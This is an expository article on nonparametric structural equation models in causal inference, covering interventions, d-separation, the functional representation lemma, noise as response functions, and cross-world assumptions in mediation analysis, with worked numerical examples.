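# Nonparametric structural equation models as a modelling assumption for learning: what they permit and what they exclude

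## What is a nonparametric structural equation model?

A nonparametric structural equation model is a mathematical description of how a set of variables get their values. Each variable has its own equation, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and one unobserved input representing everything else that affects it. The equations are called "structural" because they are causal. They describe both what happens when the system is left alone and what would happen if someone changed part of it. The model is "nonparametric" because the modeller does not commit to the shape of any function, which could be a straight line, a threshold, a product of two causes, or a curve with no standard name.

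Older structural equation models in economics and social science fixed the form of each equation in advance, usually as a weighted sum, and modellers then estimated the weights. A nonparametric model leaves the form open, but the modeller still has to decide which variables enter which equation, what to assume about the unobserved inputs, and what happens to the other equations when someone changes one.

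### The equations and the graph

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define the model through a list of observed variables V1, …, Vp, a matching list of noise variables ε1, …, εp, and a list of functions f1, …, fp, such that

Vj = fj(PAj, εj) for every j.

PAj is the set of direct causes of Vj, which the literature calls its parents. Their illustration is a job-training programme. Let L be a person's education and motivation, A whether the person enrols, and Y whether the person later has work. The model is then

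L = fL(εL),  A = fA(L, εA),  Y = fY(L, A, εY).

The noise variable εY stands for everything other than L and A that affects whether someone finds work, such as health, local employers or a cousin who owns a shop. It need not include measurement error. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses the customary name "error term" but calls it a misnomer because it suggests a fault in the model.

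All the randomness in such a model enters through the noise variables. To simulate one person's data, we draw a value for each noise variable and work through the equations, with causes before effects. Repeating this a thousand times gives a sample of a thousand people. A full specification, which includes every function and the noise distribution, therefore determines the distribution of the observed variables. In practice nobody has the full specification, and the modeller usually has a graph instead.

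The graph follows from the equations. It has one node for each observed variable, and an arrow into each variable from every observed variable on the right-hand side of its equation. The noise variables are usually omitted. Including an arrow assumes very little, because the effect may be large or small, increasing or decreasing. Omitting one is a stronger assumption. If Z does not appear in the equation for Y, then changing Z while holding Y's listed causes and its noise fixed does not change Y. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat this as an empirical claim about the world.

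*Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) adopts the convention that every listed cause must make a difference to the output for at least some values. This rules out equations such as Y = 0·X + NY, which includes X even though Y does not depend on it. The graph should also contain no loops, so that the equations can be worked through in order. The general definition allows loops, but a system with loops may have no solution, or several.

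Now take a small system in which Y is the target, meaning the variable that a learner wants to predict or explain:

X1 = N1,  Y = X1 + NY,  X3 = N3,  X2 = Y + X3 + N2.

The four noise variables are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1 (and normal, for the calculations below). The graph is X1 → Y → X2 ← X3, so X1 is a direct cause of the target Y, X2 is an effect of Y, and X3 is another cause of X2 that has no influence on Y. The linear equations keep the arithmetic easy, but they are only one of many systems that fit this graph. A nonparametric model with the same graph allows Y = fY(X1, NY) for any function fY.

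### Why the equals sign is an assignment

Y = X1 + NY and X1 = Y − NY are the same equation in algebra, but as structural equations they make conflicting causal claims. In the first, X1 and the noise together produce Y. In the second, Y produces X1, so anyone who acted on it would try to change X1 by changing Y. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, reads the equals sign as "is determined by". Sjölander writes ":=", which many programming languages use to assign a value to a variable. Peters and colleagues avoid the phrase "structural equation", preferring "structural assignment".

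The more tempting confusion is with regression. In the example Y has variance 2, X2 has variance 4, and their covariance is 2, so a regression of Y on X2 has slope 2/4 and yields

Y = 0.5·X2 + R,

where R is uncorrelated with X2. This is a perfectly correct equation. Someone who sees X2 and has to guess Y should use it. On paper it looks like the same kind of object as Y = X1 + NY, and Wang and colleagues concede that a nonparametric structural model appears, on the surface, identical to a nonparametric regression model. The difference lies in what the modeller has signed up to. A regression equation holds for the population as observed, with no commitment beyond that. A structural equation comes with a further promise about a population in which somebody has removed or replaced one of the other equations.

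### Intervention and autonomy

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value or a new rule and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting X to the value x is written do(X = x). In a randomised experiment, the new rule assigns X by coin flip instead of by whatever determined it before.

Suppose we set X1 to 2. This replaces the equation X1 = N1 with X1 = 2, so the equation for Y, the target, becomes Y = 2 + NY. The mean of Y rises from 0 to 2, and its variance falls from 2 to 1 because X1 no longer varies. The intervention also changes X2 but not X3. If we instead set X2 to 2, or to any other value, we replace the equation for X2. The mean of Y stays at 0 and its variance at 2, because X2 does not appear in the equation for Y.

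| | Mean of Y | Variance of Y | Mean of X2 | Variance of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| do(X1 = 2) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Seeing that X1 is 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| do(X2 = 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Seeing that X2 is 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last two rows are the reason for having a separate notation. A learner who sees X2 = 2 should raise the guess for Y to 1, because a high X2 is evidence of a high Y, but forcing X2 to 2 provides no such evidence. For X1, seeing a value and setting it lead to the same guess for Y, and Peters and colleagues show that this is always true of a variable without parents in the graph.

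The gap between good prediction and useful intervention can be much larger than this. Peters and colleagues give a chain X1 → Y → X2 in which the noise in X2 has a variance of only 0.1. The best prediction of Y from X2 has a mean squared error of about 0.1, compared with 1 for the best prediction from X1. But intervening on X2 does not change Y, because X2 is an effect of Y.

All of this depends on keeping the other equations, which the mathematics of functions doesn't justify. It requires the assumption that, in the system being modelled, changing one equation leaves the others unchanged. Economists named this assumption autonomy, and later authors also call it "modularity" or "invariance". In the job-training case, suppose an agency starts assigning people to the programme, so that the old rule for enrolment, fA, no longer applies. Autonomy requires that fY stay the same, so that a person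 with a given background and given noise gets the same result from the course whether that person chose it or was sent. This could fail if people sent against their will learn nothing. The modified equations would then give the wrong forecast, however well the original ones fitted the data.

### Potential outcomes

A potential outcome is the value a variable would take in a given unit, such as a person, if other variables had stated values. One school of causal inference, which goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, starts from potential outcomes and makes assumptions about them directly. In a structural model, potential outcomes follow from the equations, and Pearl (2014) describes how to derive them in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*. A unit in such a model is one set of noise values. To find a potential outcome for that unit, one keeps its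 noise values, replaces the equation for each variable being set with the stated value, and solves the system again.

A unit with N1 = 1, NY = 0.5, N3 = −1 and N2 = 0 has observed values X1 = 1, Y = 1.5, X3 = −1 and X2 = 0.5. If X1 had been 3, the same unit would have had Y = 3.5 and X2 = 2.5. If X2 had been 3, Y would still have been 1.5. Setting X1 to 1, its observed value, would have changed nothing. This last property is called consistency, and it connects potential outcomes to data because a person's observed outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment that person received. Missing arrows also restrict potential outcomes. Because X3 is absent from the equation for Y, the potential outcome Y(x1, x3) equals Y(x1) for every unit and every value of x3.

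In the linear example, raising X1 by one unit raises Y by one unit for everybody. With unrestricted functions, the effect can vary between units. If Y = X1·NY, the same increase in X1 would raise Y for units whose NY is positive and lower it for units whose NY is negative. Researchers therefore often estimate an average. For the training programme, the average causal effect is the mean of fY(L, 1, εY) − fY(L, 0, εY) over the population, which is employment with everyone enrolled minus employment with no one enrolled. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person.

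### What the graph implies about the data

Suppose the noise variables are also jointly independent. This extra assumption is stronger than it looks, but under it the graph alone implies that certain variables are independent of each other once others are held fixed, even if every function is unknown. The rule for finding these independences, d-separation (the d is for "directional"), is based on which paths between two variables are open. A path is any sequence of arrows joining them, whichever way the arrows point.

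In a chain such as X1 → Y → X2, the outer variables are dependent because X1 affects X2 through Y. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks the chain and removes this dependence, so someone who already knows Y learns nothing more about X2 from X1. X1 and X2 have covariance 1, and the part that runs through Y is 1·2/2 = 1, so their covariance given Y is 0.

A fork has a common cause in the middle. The running example contains no fork, but Peters and colleagues describe a real one. In 1999 researchers reported that children who slept with a night light were more often short-sighted. Later studies traced the association to the parents. Short-sighted parents more often put a light in the child's room, and they also pass on their short sight. The graph is night light ← parents' myopia → child's myopia. Night light and child's myopia are dependent, but they become independent among children whose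 parents have the same eyesight. A fork therefore implies the same independences as a chain, but under this graph removing the night light would not improve the child's eyesight.

A collider has two arrows meeting in the middle, as in Y → X2 ← X3. Y and X3 are independent to begin with, but conditioning on X2 makes them dependent. Among units with X2 = 2, for example, a high X3 leaves less of that total to come from Y, so high values of X3 go with low values of Y. Conditioning on X2 changes their correlation from zero to about −0.58. The dependence comes entirely from looking at units with the same X2, not from any causal influence between Y and X3.

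A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants (the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward) is in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S. An unblocked path allows the two variables to be dependent given S but doesn't guarantee it, because effects along two unblocked paths can cancel.

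The same information fits into one formula, the Markov factorisation. When the noise is independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents only:

p(v1, …, vp) = p(v1 | pa1) · … · p(vp | pap).

The reason is short. Once the parents of a variable have their values, the only thing still random about it is its own noise, and that noise is independent of whatever produced the variables earlier in the order. For the running example the formula reads

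p(x1, x3, y, x2) = p(x1) · p(x3) · p(y | x1) · p(x2 | y, x3).

Without any causal assumptions, the joint distribution of any four variables can be written as p(x1) · p(x3 | x1) · p(y | x1, x3) · p(x2 | x1, y, x3). The graph's factorization removes x1 from the factor for x3, x3 from the factor for y, and x1 from the factor for x2. Each removal is an independence assumption that a large enough data set could contradict. None of these assumptions requires the equations to be linear.

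### Where the model came from

The diagrams are older than the equations in their present form. Around 1920 the biologist Sewall Wright drew path diagrams for guinea pigs, with arrows from sire and dam to offspring and a number on each arrow for the importance of that path. In the following decades, economists wrote systems of simultaneous linear equations and argued over what the coefficients meant. In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo noted that in such a system the term ax in y = ax + ε is in general not the expected value of y given x, which left open what a meant. According to Pearl's 2014 essay, Haavelmo turned from passive prediction to "a problem of government planning". If the government adjusts its spending to hold national income constant, the equation for income changes, the equations for consumption and investment stay the same, and the altered system gives the forecast.

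In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, the economists Wold and Strotz (1960) interpreted the parameters of simultaneous linear systems causally by treating such a system as an approximation to an underlying causal chain, or as a description of the chain's equilibrium. Pearl credits them with the first explicit proposal to represent an intervention by deleting an equation. The epidemiologist James Robins took a different approach in 1986, using trees of possible events to develop a model that Wang and colleagues describe as mathematically equivalent to a nonparametric structural equation model with no assumption on the noise.

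The version of the model with unspecified functions and mutually independent noise came from computer science. Pearl's 1995 paper cites Pearl and Verma's *A Theory of Inferred Causation* (1991) for this version and combines it with directed graphs, d-separation and the replacement of equations. The 1995 paper uses the notation set(x) for an intervention, while later work uses do(x). Pearl's subsequent book on causality became the standard reference for the framework.

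It also helped to spread an ambiguity about whether the noise terms must be independent. Many authors now call these models structural causal models, and Wang and colleagues point out that the 2009 edition of Pearl's book contains two definitions, one that requires independent noise and one that does not. Peters and colleagues include independence in their definition. Wang and colleagues use NPSEM for the equations alone and NPSEM-IE, for "independent errors", when they add the assumption. Since the Markov factorisation depends on that assumption, a reader who sees "structural causal model" in a paper has to check which definition the paper uses.

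## What does it mean to assume nothing about the functions?

For a single pair of variables, the equation Y = f(X, N), with noise N independent of X, doesn't restrict the data. Whatever the joint distribution of X and Y, some function f and some independent noise variable N reproduce it exactly. Information theorists call this result the functional representation lemma.

### The functional representation lemma

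For any random variables X and Y, there is a function f and a noise variable U, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of X, such that the pair (X, f(X, U)) has the same joint distribution as (X, Y).

When Y is a real number, the proof builds f explicitly, and Peters and colleagues give it in a few lines. Let F(y | x) be the probability that Y is at most y when X = x. Its inverse turns a probability back into a value of Y:

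F⁻¹(u | x) = the smallest y for which F(y | x) ≥ u.

Now define f(x, u) = F⁻¹(u | x). By the definition of the inverse, F⁻¹(u | x) ≤ y exactly when u ≤ F(y | x). The probability that a uniform U falls at or below a number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, so

P(f(x, U) ≤ y) = P(U ≤ F(y | x)) = F(y | x).

Since U is independent of X, conditioning on X = x does not change the distribution of U. So for every x, f(X, U) given X = x has the same distribution as Y given X = x, and therefore (X, f(X, U)) and (X, Y) have the same joint distribution.

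If Y is continuous, U can be read as a person's rank among people with the same X, so someone with U = 0.9 is at the 90th percentile of that group. In the running example, Y given X1 = x1 is normal with mean x1 and variance 1, so the construction gives Y = X1 + Φ⁻¹(U), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A person with U = 0.5 has Y = X1, and one with U = 0.975 has Y = X1 + 1.96. Writing NY for Φ⁻¹(U) gives the original equation, Y = X1 + NY.

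The lemma also holds when Y is a vector. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) includes this version under the name "transfer theorem". Shen, Guo and Bach (2026) note in *Generalized Engression Models* that the noise can have any distribution on the real numbers, not just a uniform one, provided no single value has positive probability. A normal variable meets this condition, but a coin flip does not, because it would allow Y at most two values for each x.

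Shen and colleagues use such a representation for prediction. They train a neural network to turn covariates and random noise into draws of an outcome. In one application, the outcome is which of 242 plant species are present on a plot of arctic land. The fitted model has the form of a structural equation, but it is trained to estimate a conditional distribution, and the training would work just as well if the covariates were effects of the outcome.

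For a system of several variables, Wang and colleagues apply the lemma to each factor of the Markov factorisation, using a separate uniform noise variable for each equation, with all of them jointly independent. The resulting equations reproduce the observed distribution. They also reproduce the result that the causal graph implies for every intervention, because an intervention removes the factor for the variable being set and keeps the others, which the equations already match. A modeller who assumes independent noise can therefore also assume that it is uniform without losing generality about observed data or interventions.

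### One distribution, two causal directions

The lemma provides an equation for Y in terms of X and, with the letters exchanged, one for X in terms of Y. *Identifiability of Causal Graphs using Functional Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2012) credits the underlying result to Darmois (1951) and gives it as the reason a method that infers causal direction from the joint distribution of two variables must restrict the functions.

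Suppose that X = 1 means that a person owns running shoes and Y = 1 means that the person exercises every week. Half the population owns running shoes. Among owners 80% exercise, and among the rest 40% do:

P(X = 1) = 0.5,  P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8,  P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.4.

One explanation is that shoes get people to exercise. Let NX and NY be independent uniform variables, and let X = 1 (the person has shoes) when NX > 0.5. Then let Y = 1 (the person exercises) when NY > 0.6 for people without shoes, and when NY > 0.2 for people with them. These thresholds come from the inverse distribution function, since the probability that Y = 0 is 0.6 without shoes and 0.2 with them.

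The opposite explanation is that people who exercise buy shoes. Overall, 0.5·0.8 + 0.5·0.4 = 60% of people exercise. By Bayes' rule, 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 of those who exercise own shoes, compared with 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 of those who don't. A model of this explanation uses two new independent uniform variables, MY and MX. It sets Y = 1 when MY > 0.4, and X = 1 when MX > 1/3 for people who exercise and when MX > 3/4 for people who don't.

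Both systems give the same four joint probabilities: 0.4 for shoes and exercise, 0.1 for shoes alone, 0.2 for exercise alone and 0.3 for neither. But they predict different outcomes if somebody hands out shoes.

| | X → Y | Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y = 1) after seeing X = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y = 1) under do(X = 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| P(Y = 1) under do(X = 0) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| P(X = 1) under do(Y = 1) | 0.5 | 0.67 |
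| P(X = 1) under do(Y = 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the first system, giving everyone shoes raises the share who exercise from 60% to 80%. In the second, the share stays at 60% because shoes do not appear in the equation for exercise. No survey of shoes and exercise can distinguish the two systems, however many people it covers.

The same thing can happen with simple equations. Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues (2023), in *DRCFS*, a paper on selecting the causes of a target from a list of candidate variables, compare two systems with normal noise:

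X = N1,  Y = X + ε1,  where both noise variables have variance 1;

Y = ε2,  X = 0.5·Y + N2,  where ε2 has variance 2 and N2 has variance 0.5.

In both systems, X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. These values fully determine a normal distribution with mean zero, so the two distributions are identical. But if we set X to 2, the mean of Y becomes 2 in the first system and stays at 0 in the second. The first system is also the X1 → Y part of the running example.

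### Any causal order

The chain rule of probability factors any joint distribution into the conditional distributions of each variable given all the variables before it, and this works for every order. Applying the lemma to each factor gives a structural model with independent noise, whose graph has an arrow to each variable from every variable before it. Four variables have 24 possible orders, so at least 24 such models fit any distribution of four variables, each with a different causal order.

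For the running example, the order X2, X3, Y, X1 puts the effect of the target first and its cause last. Working through the normal distributions gives

X2 = M2,  X3 = X2/4 + M3,  Y = (2/3)·(X2 − X3) + MY,  X1 = Y/2 + M1,

where the noise variables are normal and independent, with variances 4, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. This system has exactly the same joint distribution as the original one, but the target's direct causes are now X2 and X3, and the original cause, X1, has become an effect. Setting X2 to 2 now raises the mean of Y to 1 instead of leaving it at 0.

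The reordered system needs four arrows instead of three, and it is fine-tuned. Although X3 has an arrow into Y, the two are independent in the data because X3's direct influence exactly cancels the dependence created by their common cause, X2. A learner might reasonably disfavor a system that relies on such a cancellation, but that requires a further assumption that the equations do not contain.

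Neither more data nor a better learning algorithm removes the problem. Peters and colleagues point out that a finite sample doesn't determine the distribution, and that even complete knowledge of the distribution usually doesn't determine the causal model. *CDFM* (Qiao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same limit. It trains a neural network on a large collection of artificial causal systems, and the network then takes a table of data and returns a causal graph. This doesn't get around the lemma, because the guarantee of finding the right graph applies only if the collection of possible mechanisms is narrow enough that no wrong graph can produce the same distribution as the right one.

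### Noise as a choice among functions

In the equation Y = f(X, N), each value of the noise N gives an ordinary function from X to Y. If X and Y have finitely many values, there are only finitely many such functions. When both are binary, there are four: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y equals X, or Y is the opposite of X. However complicated N is, it can only select one of these four. Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025) call noise in this form a "response-function variable" in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*.

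In the shoe example, each function describes a type of person. Some never exercise, some always do, some exercise only if they have shoes, and some only if they have none. In the model built from the inverse distribution function, 20% of people never exercise (NY up to 0.2), 40% exercise only if they have shoes (NY between 0.2 and 0.6), 40% always exercise (NY above 0.6), and nobody exercises only if they have no shoes.

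Other divisions fit equally well. The shares of the four types must add up to 1, which leaves three free numbers, but the data on Y given X provide only two constraints, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out. The always-1 and same-as-X types must together make up 80% of the population, and the always-1 and opposite-of-X types 40%. A randomised experiment adds no third constraint, because setting X gives the same probabilities as observing it when X → Y is the right graph and the noise is independent.

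| How the noise works | Always 0 | Always 1 | Same as X | Opposite of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One uniform number, as above | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Separate draws for X = 0 and X = 1 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| As many "opposite" people as possible | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

All three rows give P(Y = 1) = 0.8 under do(X = 1) and 0.4 under do(X = 0). They differ only in what they imply about individuals, such as whether shoes would put anyone off exercise.

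The function and the noise are not unique even when the graph is known. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives an example with continuous variables. Patients in a trial receive a random dose T between 0 and 10, and their health is m(T) + U, where m is a fixed curve and U is standard normal noise. A second model adds U at doses below 5 and subtracts it at doses above 5. Since U and −U have the same distribution, the trial would produce the same distribution of data under either model. In a third model, each patient's noise is a random curve with one value for every dose, and their health is the value at the dose they receive. If treatment and outcome were both binary, the noise would instead determine which of the four possible functions from treatment to outcome applies to each patient.

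Peters and colleagues observe that recoding the noise values one-to-one and adjusting the function to compensate changes nothing, including what the model implies about individuals. Noise variables that look different can also lead to the same result. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017), for example, uses one random waiting time for each possible value of Y as its noise.

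The construction in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* divides each waiting time by the probability of the corresponding value given X, then sets Y to the value with the smallest result. For a person with shoes, it divides one waiting time by 0.2 and the other by 0.8. The noise is now a pair of numbers, but the four types of people occur in the same proportions as in the first row of the table.

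The number of functions grows very fast with the number of parents. If Y has m possible values and its parents have r possible combinations of values, there are m^r functions. For a binary Y with k binary parents this is 2^(2^k), which gives 4 functions with one parent, 16 with two, 256 with three, 65,536 with four and about 4.3 billion with five. Five parents have 32 combinations of values, so even unlimited data on Y given its parents determine only 32 probabilities.

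Reproducing the data takes far fewer functions than that. Kocaoglu, Dimakis and colleagues (2016), in *Entropic Causal Inference*, prove that if X and Y each have n values, a noise variable with n(n − 1) + 1 values is enough to reproduce any joint distribution. This is because, for each value of X, the inverse distribution function cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at n − 1 points. The n values of X therefore give at most n(n − 1) cuts and n(n − 1) + 1 pieces, and all noise values within one piece select the same function. The shoe example has cuts at 0.2 and 0.6, so it has three pieces and three types of people. With n = 10, 91 noise values are enough, although there are ten billion functions.

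### What "nonparametric" does not mean

People often hear more in the word than the lack of a prescribed formula.

The function in the lemma only has to be measurable, a very weak condition which ensures that f(X, U) is a random variable with well-defined probabilities. It need not be smooth and can jump anywhere. Shen and colleagues obtain a continuous function for their models only under extra conditions on the distribution. In practice, statisticians who estimate an unspecified function usually assume some smoothness, because a finite sample contains no information about how an unrestricted function behaves between the observed points. The resulting model is still nonparametric, but it assumes more than the structural equations require.

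Additive noise is a much stronger restriction. The equation Y = f(X) + N, with f an unspecified curve and N independent of X, is often called "nonparametric" too, but it requires the spread of Y around the curve to be the same at every value of X. This rules out an equation such as Y = X·N, where the spread grows with the size of X. It also rules out the shoe example, in both directions. If f(0) + N and f(1) + N can each take both 0 and 1 and no other values, then f(0) and f(1) must be equal, and people with and without shoes would exercise at the same rate. The general equation Y = f(X, N) fits those data.

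### Missing arrows, independent noise and autonomy

If the functions exclude nothing, any restriction the model imposes must come from its other parts. Missing arrows and independent noise restrict the observed data only in combination. In the running example, the missing arrow from X3 to Y rules out a correlation between them only if the noise is independent. Otherwise, a dependence between N3 and NY could explain the correlation without any change to the equations. In an extreme case from Quinzan and colleagues, X = N and Y = ε, with no arrow between X and Y. If N and ε are always equal, this model produces the same data as one with the equation Y = X.

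Autonomy matters when someone intervenes. Suppose an experimenter gives shoes to a random half of the population and finds that 80% of them exercise, compared with 40% of the rest. Under autonomy, the model in which exercise leads people to buy shoes predicts 60% in both groups, so the result refutes the model only if we assume autonomy. Without autonomy, a defender of the model can reply that handing out shoes also changed the equation for exercise, and then no result of the experiment could count against the model.

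## What do the noise variables assume?

A noise variable selects one function from a variable's direct causes to the variable itself, and such a function amounts to a list of potential outcomes. In the job-training programme, let L record whether a person has a degree, A whether the person enrols and Y whether the person later has work, each coded 0 or 1. To know a person's εY is to know whether that person would have work in each of four situations: with or without a degree, and with or without the course. Wang and colleagues write the noise of the whole system in this form:

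εL = L,  εA = (A(0), A(1)),  εY = (Y(0,0), Y(0,1), Y(1,0), Y(1,1)).

A(l) is whether the person would enrol with degree status l, and Y(l, a) is whether the person would be employed with degree status l and enrolment a. The structural functions then only select the entry that applies.

If the noise variables are independent, so are these three lists. Conversely, if the lists are independent of one another, a modeller can use them as independent noise. Entries within a list can still depend on each other. For example, Y(0,0) and Y(1,1) would be closely related if well-connected people find work with or without a degree or a course. For the running example, independent noise means that X1, X3, the whole family of potential outcomes Y(x1) and the whole family X2(y, x3) are jointly independent.

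Assuming that the noise variables are independent implies no unmeasured confounding and much more. Independent errors are a routine assumption in regression, and Wang and colleagues remark that statisticians new to causal models often consider independent noise a mild assumption, while regarding "no unmeasured confounding" as extremely strong.

### How much independent noise rules out

Y(a) is a person's outcome under enrolment a, with degree status left as it is. No unmeasured confounding means that, among people with the same degree status, A is independent of Y(0) and, separately, of Y(1). A stronger form of this assumption is that A is independent of the pair (Y(0), Y(1)).

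The weaker form can hold when the stronger form fails. Suppose that within each degree group Y(0) and Y(1) are separate fair coin flips, and that people enrol exactly when the two flips agree. Enrolment is then independent of each flip taken separately, so the weaker form holds, and comparing people who enrolled with people who did not gives the correct average effect, which is zero. The stronger form fails because the course makes no difference to anyone who enrols but would change the outcome of everyone who does not, half of them for the better and half for the worse.

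Wang and colleagues measure the strength of each assumption by counting how many free parameters it leaves. Seven binary variables describe each person: L, A(0), A(1) and the four values Y(l, a). These have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so there are 127 free parameters without any assumption.

Independence between two binary variables is a single equation. The weaker form of no confounding requires it in each of two degree groups for each of two values of a, which makes 4 equations and leaves 123 free dimensions. The stronger form requires A to be independent of a pair with four possible values, which takes 3 equations in each group, 6 in all, and leaves 121 free dimensions.

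If the noise variables are independent, the probability of any combination is the product of three probabilities, one for each list. L has two possible values, so its distribution has 1 free number. The pair (A(0), A(1)) has four possible values, so its distribution has 3. The list for Y has 2⁴ = 16 possible values, so its distribution has 15. The total is 1 + 3 + 15 = 19 free numbers.

| Assumption | Free dimensions | Constraints |
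|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 0 |
| No unmeasured confounding | 123 | 4 |
| No unmeasured confounding, strong form | 121 | 6 |
| Independent noise | 19 | 108 |

Four of the 108 constraints are enough to calculate the average effect of the course from data on L, A and Y.

The 108 constraints don't restrict the observed data either. The graph has every possible arrow between L, A and Y, so by the functional representation lemma a model with independent noise fits any distribution of the three variables. That distribution has only 2³ − 1 = 7 free numbers, so even with independent noise and unlimited data, 12 of the model's numbers remain undetermined.

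### Assumptions across worlds

One constraint is that A(1) is independent of Y(0, a). A(1) is whether a person would enrol if that person had a degree, and Y(0, a) is whether the same person would have work without one. An experimenter would have to give the person a degree to observe A(1) and withhold it to observe Y(0, a). The constraint is therefore a cross-world assumption, meaning that it relates potential outcomes that can never occur together, so no experiment can test it.

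Some of the 108 constraints concern only one world. For each pair of values l and a, independent noise requires L, A(l) and Y(l, a) to be jointly independent. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (Shpitser, Richardson and Robins, 2020) describes an experiment that could check this in principle. The experimenter records a person's degree status and immediately sets it to l, then records whether the person tries to enrol and immediately sets enrolment to a, then records whether the person has work. This gives all three quantities for the same person. The experiment requires the natural values of degree status and enrolment to appear just before the experimenter overrides them, and to have no effect afterwards.

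A model that makes only these assumptions is called a single-world model. Robins introduced it in 1986 as the "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph", usually shortened to FFRCISTG. For three binary variables, it imposes 14 constraints and leaves 113 dimensions free, 94 more than a model with independent noise. For four binary variables with every arrow present, Shpitser and colleagues report a difference of 32,423 dimensions between the two models.

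When all the variables are measured, and every combination of their values occurs, the weaker model still determines the result of every intervention that sets some of them. Its graphs, called single-world intervention graphs, split each variable being set into two nodes: one for the value it would have taken naturally, which keeps the incoming arrows, and one for the value the experimenter imposes, which keeps the outgoing arrows. In the job-training graph with A set to a, the outcome becomes Y(a), and d-separation shows that A is independent of Y(a) given L. No such graph contains both Y(0) and Y(1), so none implies anything about how they are related.

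### What the extra assumptions buy

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, consider a trial that randomly assigns people to smoke (A = 1) or to stop (A = 0). A month later it records high blood pressure (M = 1), and by three months it records heart attacks (Y = 1). Smoking may damage the heart by raising blood pressure, or in other ways. The natural direct effect is meant to capture the other ways:

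NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)].

The nested potential outcome Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome a person would have if they smoked but had the blood pressure they would have had without smoking. An experimenter could make people smoke and set their blood pressure, but would not know which value to set, because nobody can observe M(0) for a person who smokes.

Independent noise gets around this. The derivation takes three lines:

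E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] · P(M(0) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(1, m)] · P(M(0) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | A = 0).

The first line splits people by their value of M(0). The second line requires Y(1, m) to be independent of M(0), which is a cross-world assumption. The last line replaces potential outcomes with data, using only the randomisation of A and the absence of confounding between M and Y among smokers. The result is the mediation formula, which Pearl derived in 2001.

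Suppose the trial gives these (invented) results:

| | Share with high blood pressure | Heart attacks, normal pressure | Heart attacks, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped smoking | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| Smoked | 50% | 4% | 10% |

The overall risk is 3.2% for those who stopped and 7% for those who smoked, so the total effect is 3.8 percentage points. The mediation formula weights the smokers' risks by the blood pressure distribution of those who stopped, which gives 0.7 · 4% + 0.3 · 10% = 5.8%. The natural direct effect is therefore 5.8 − 3.2 = 2.6 percentage points.

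Now suppose that 30% of people carry a gene variant. Among non-smokers, carriers have high blood pressure and non-carriers do not, but the variant does not affect the risk of a heart attack at a given blood pressure. Among smokers, half of carriers and half of non-carriers have high blood pressure. The variant also makes smoke more dangerous to the heart, raising smokers' risk of a heart attack from 1% to 11% at normal blood pressure and from 4% to 24% at high blood pressure.

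Averaged over the population, these numbers reproduce every entry in the table. They also give the same results as the independent-noise model for every trial that randomises smoking, blood pressure or both. But the people with M(0) = 1 are now exactly the carriers, so the mean of Y(1, M(0)) is 0.3 · 24% + 0.7 · 1% = 7.9%. The true natural direct effect is 4.7 points rather than 2.6, and no trial on the three measured variables would reveal the error.

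Without the cross-world assumption, the data only place the effect in a range. Robins and Richardson derive the tightest possible limits under the single-world model and find that they can be quite informative. In this example the limits are not very informative, because the effect could be anything from −3.2 to 10.8 points.

### Robins and Richardson against Pearl

The gene example illustrates Robins and Richardson's objection. An investigator who assumes independent noise will believe that the mediation formula gives the right answer, but no intervention on the variables in the graph can refute the assumption or the estimate. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (Wang, Zhou and Richardson, 2016) examines how to estimate effects on memory when some patients die before the test, and gives the same warning about its own use of such a model. It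 adds that the conditions it needs can also hold with dependent noise.

Richardson and Robins debated this with Pearl in 2010 on his research group's blog, in an exchange titled *On Mediation, counterfactuals and manipulations*. Pearl replied that counterfactuals get their meaning from the laws of physics, so they are well defined before anyone considers a particular intervention. He gave the example of Newton, who attributed the tides to the moon without imagining how to move it. Richardson answered that this argument was aimed at someone who rejects counterfactuals, which he and Robins did not. They objected that anyone who writes down such a model must claim to know things that even colleagues running randomised experiments on the same variables would not know.

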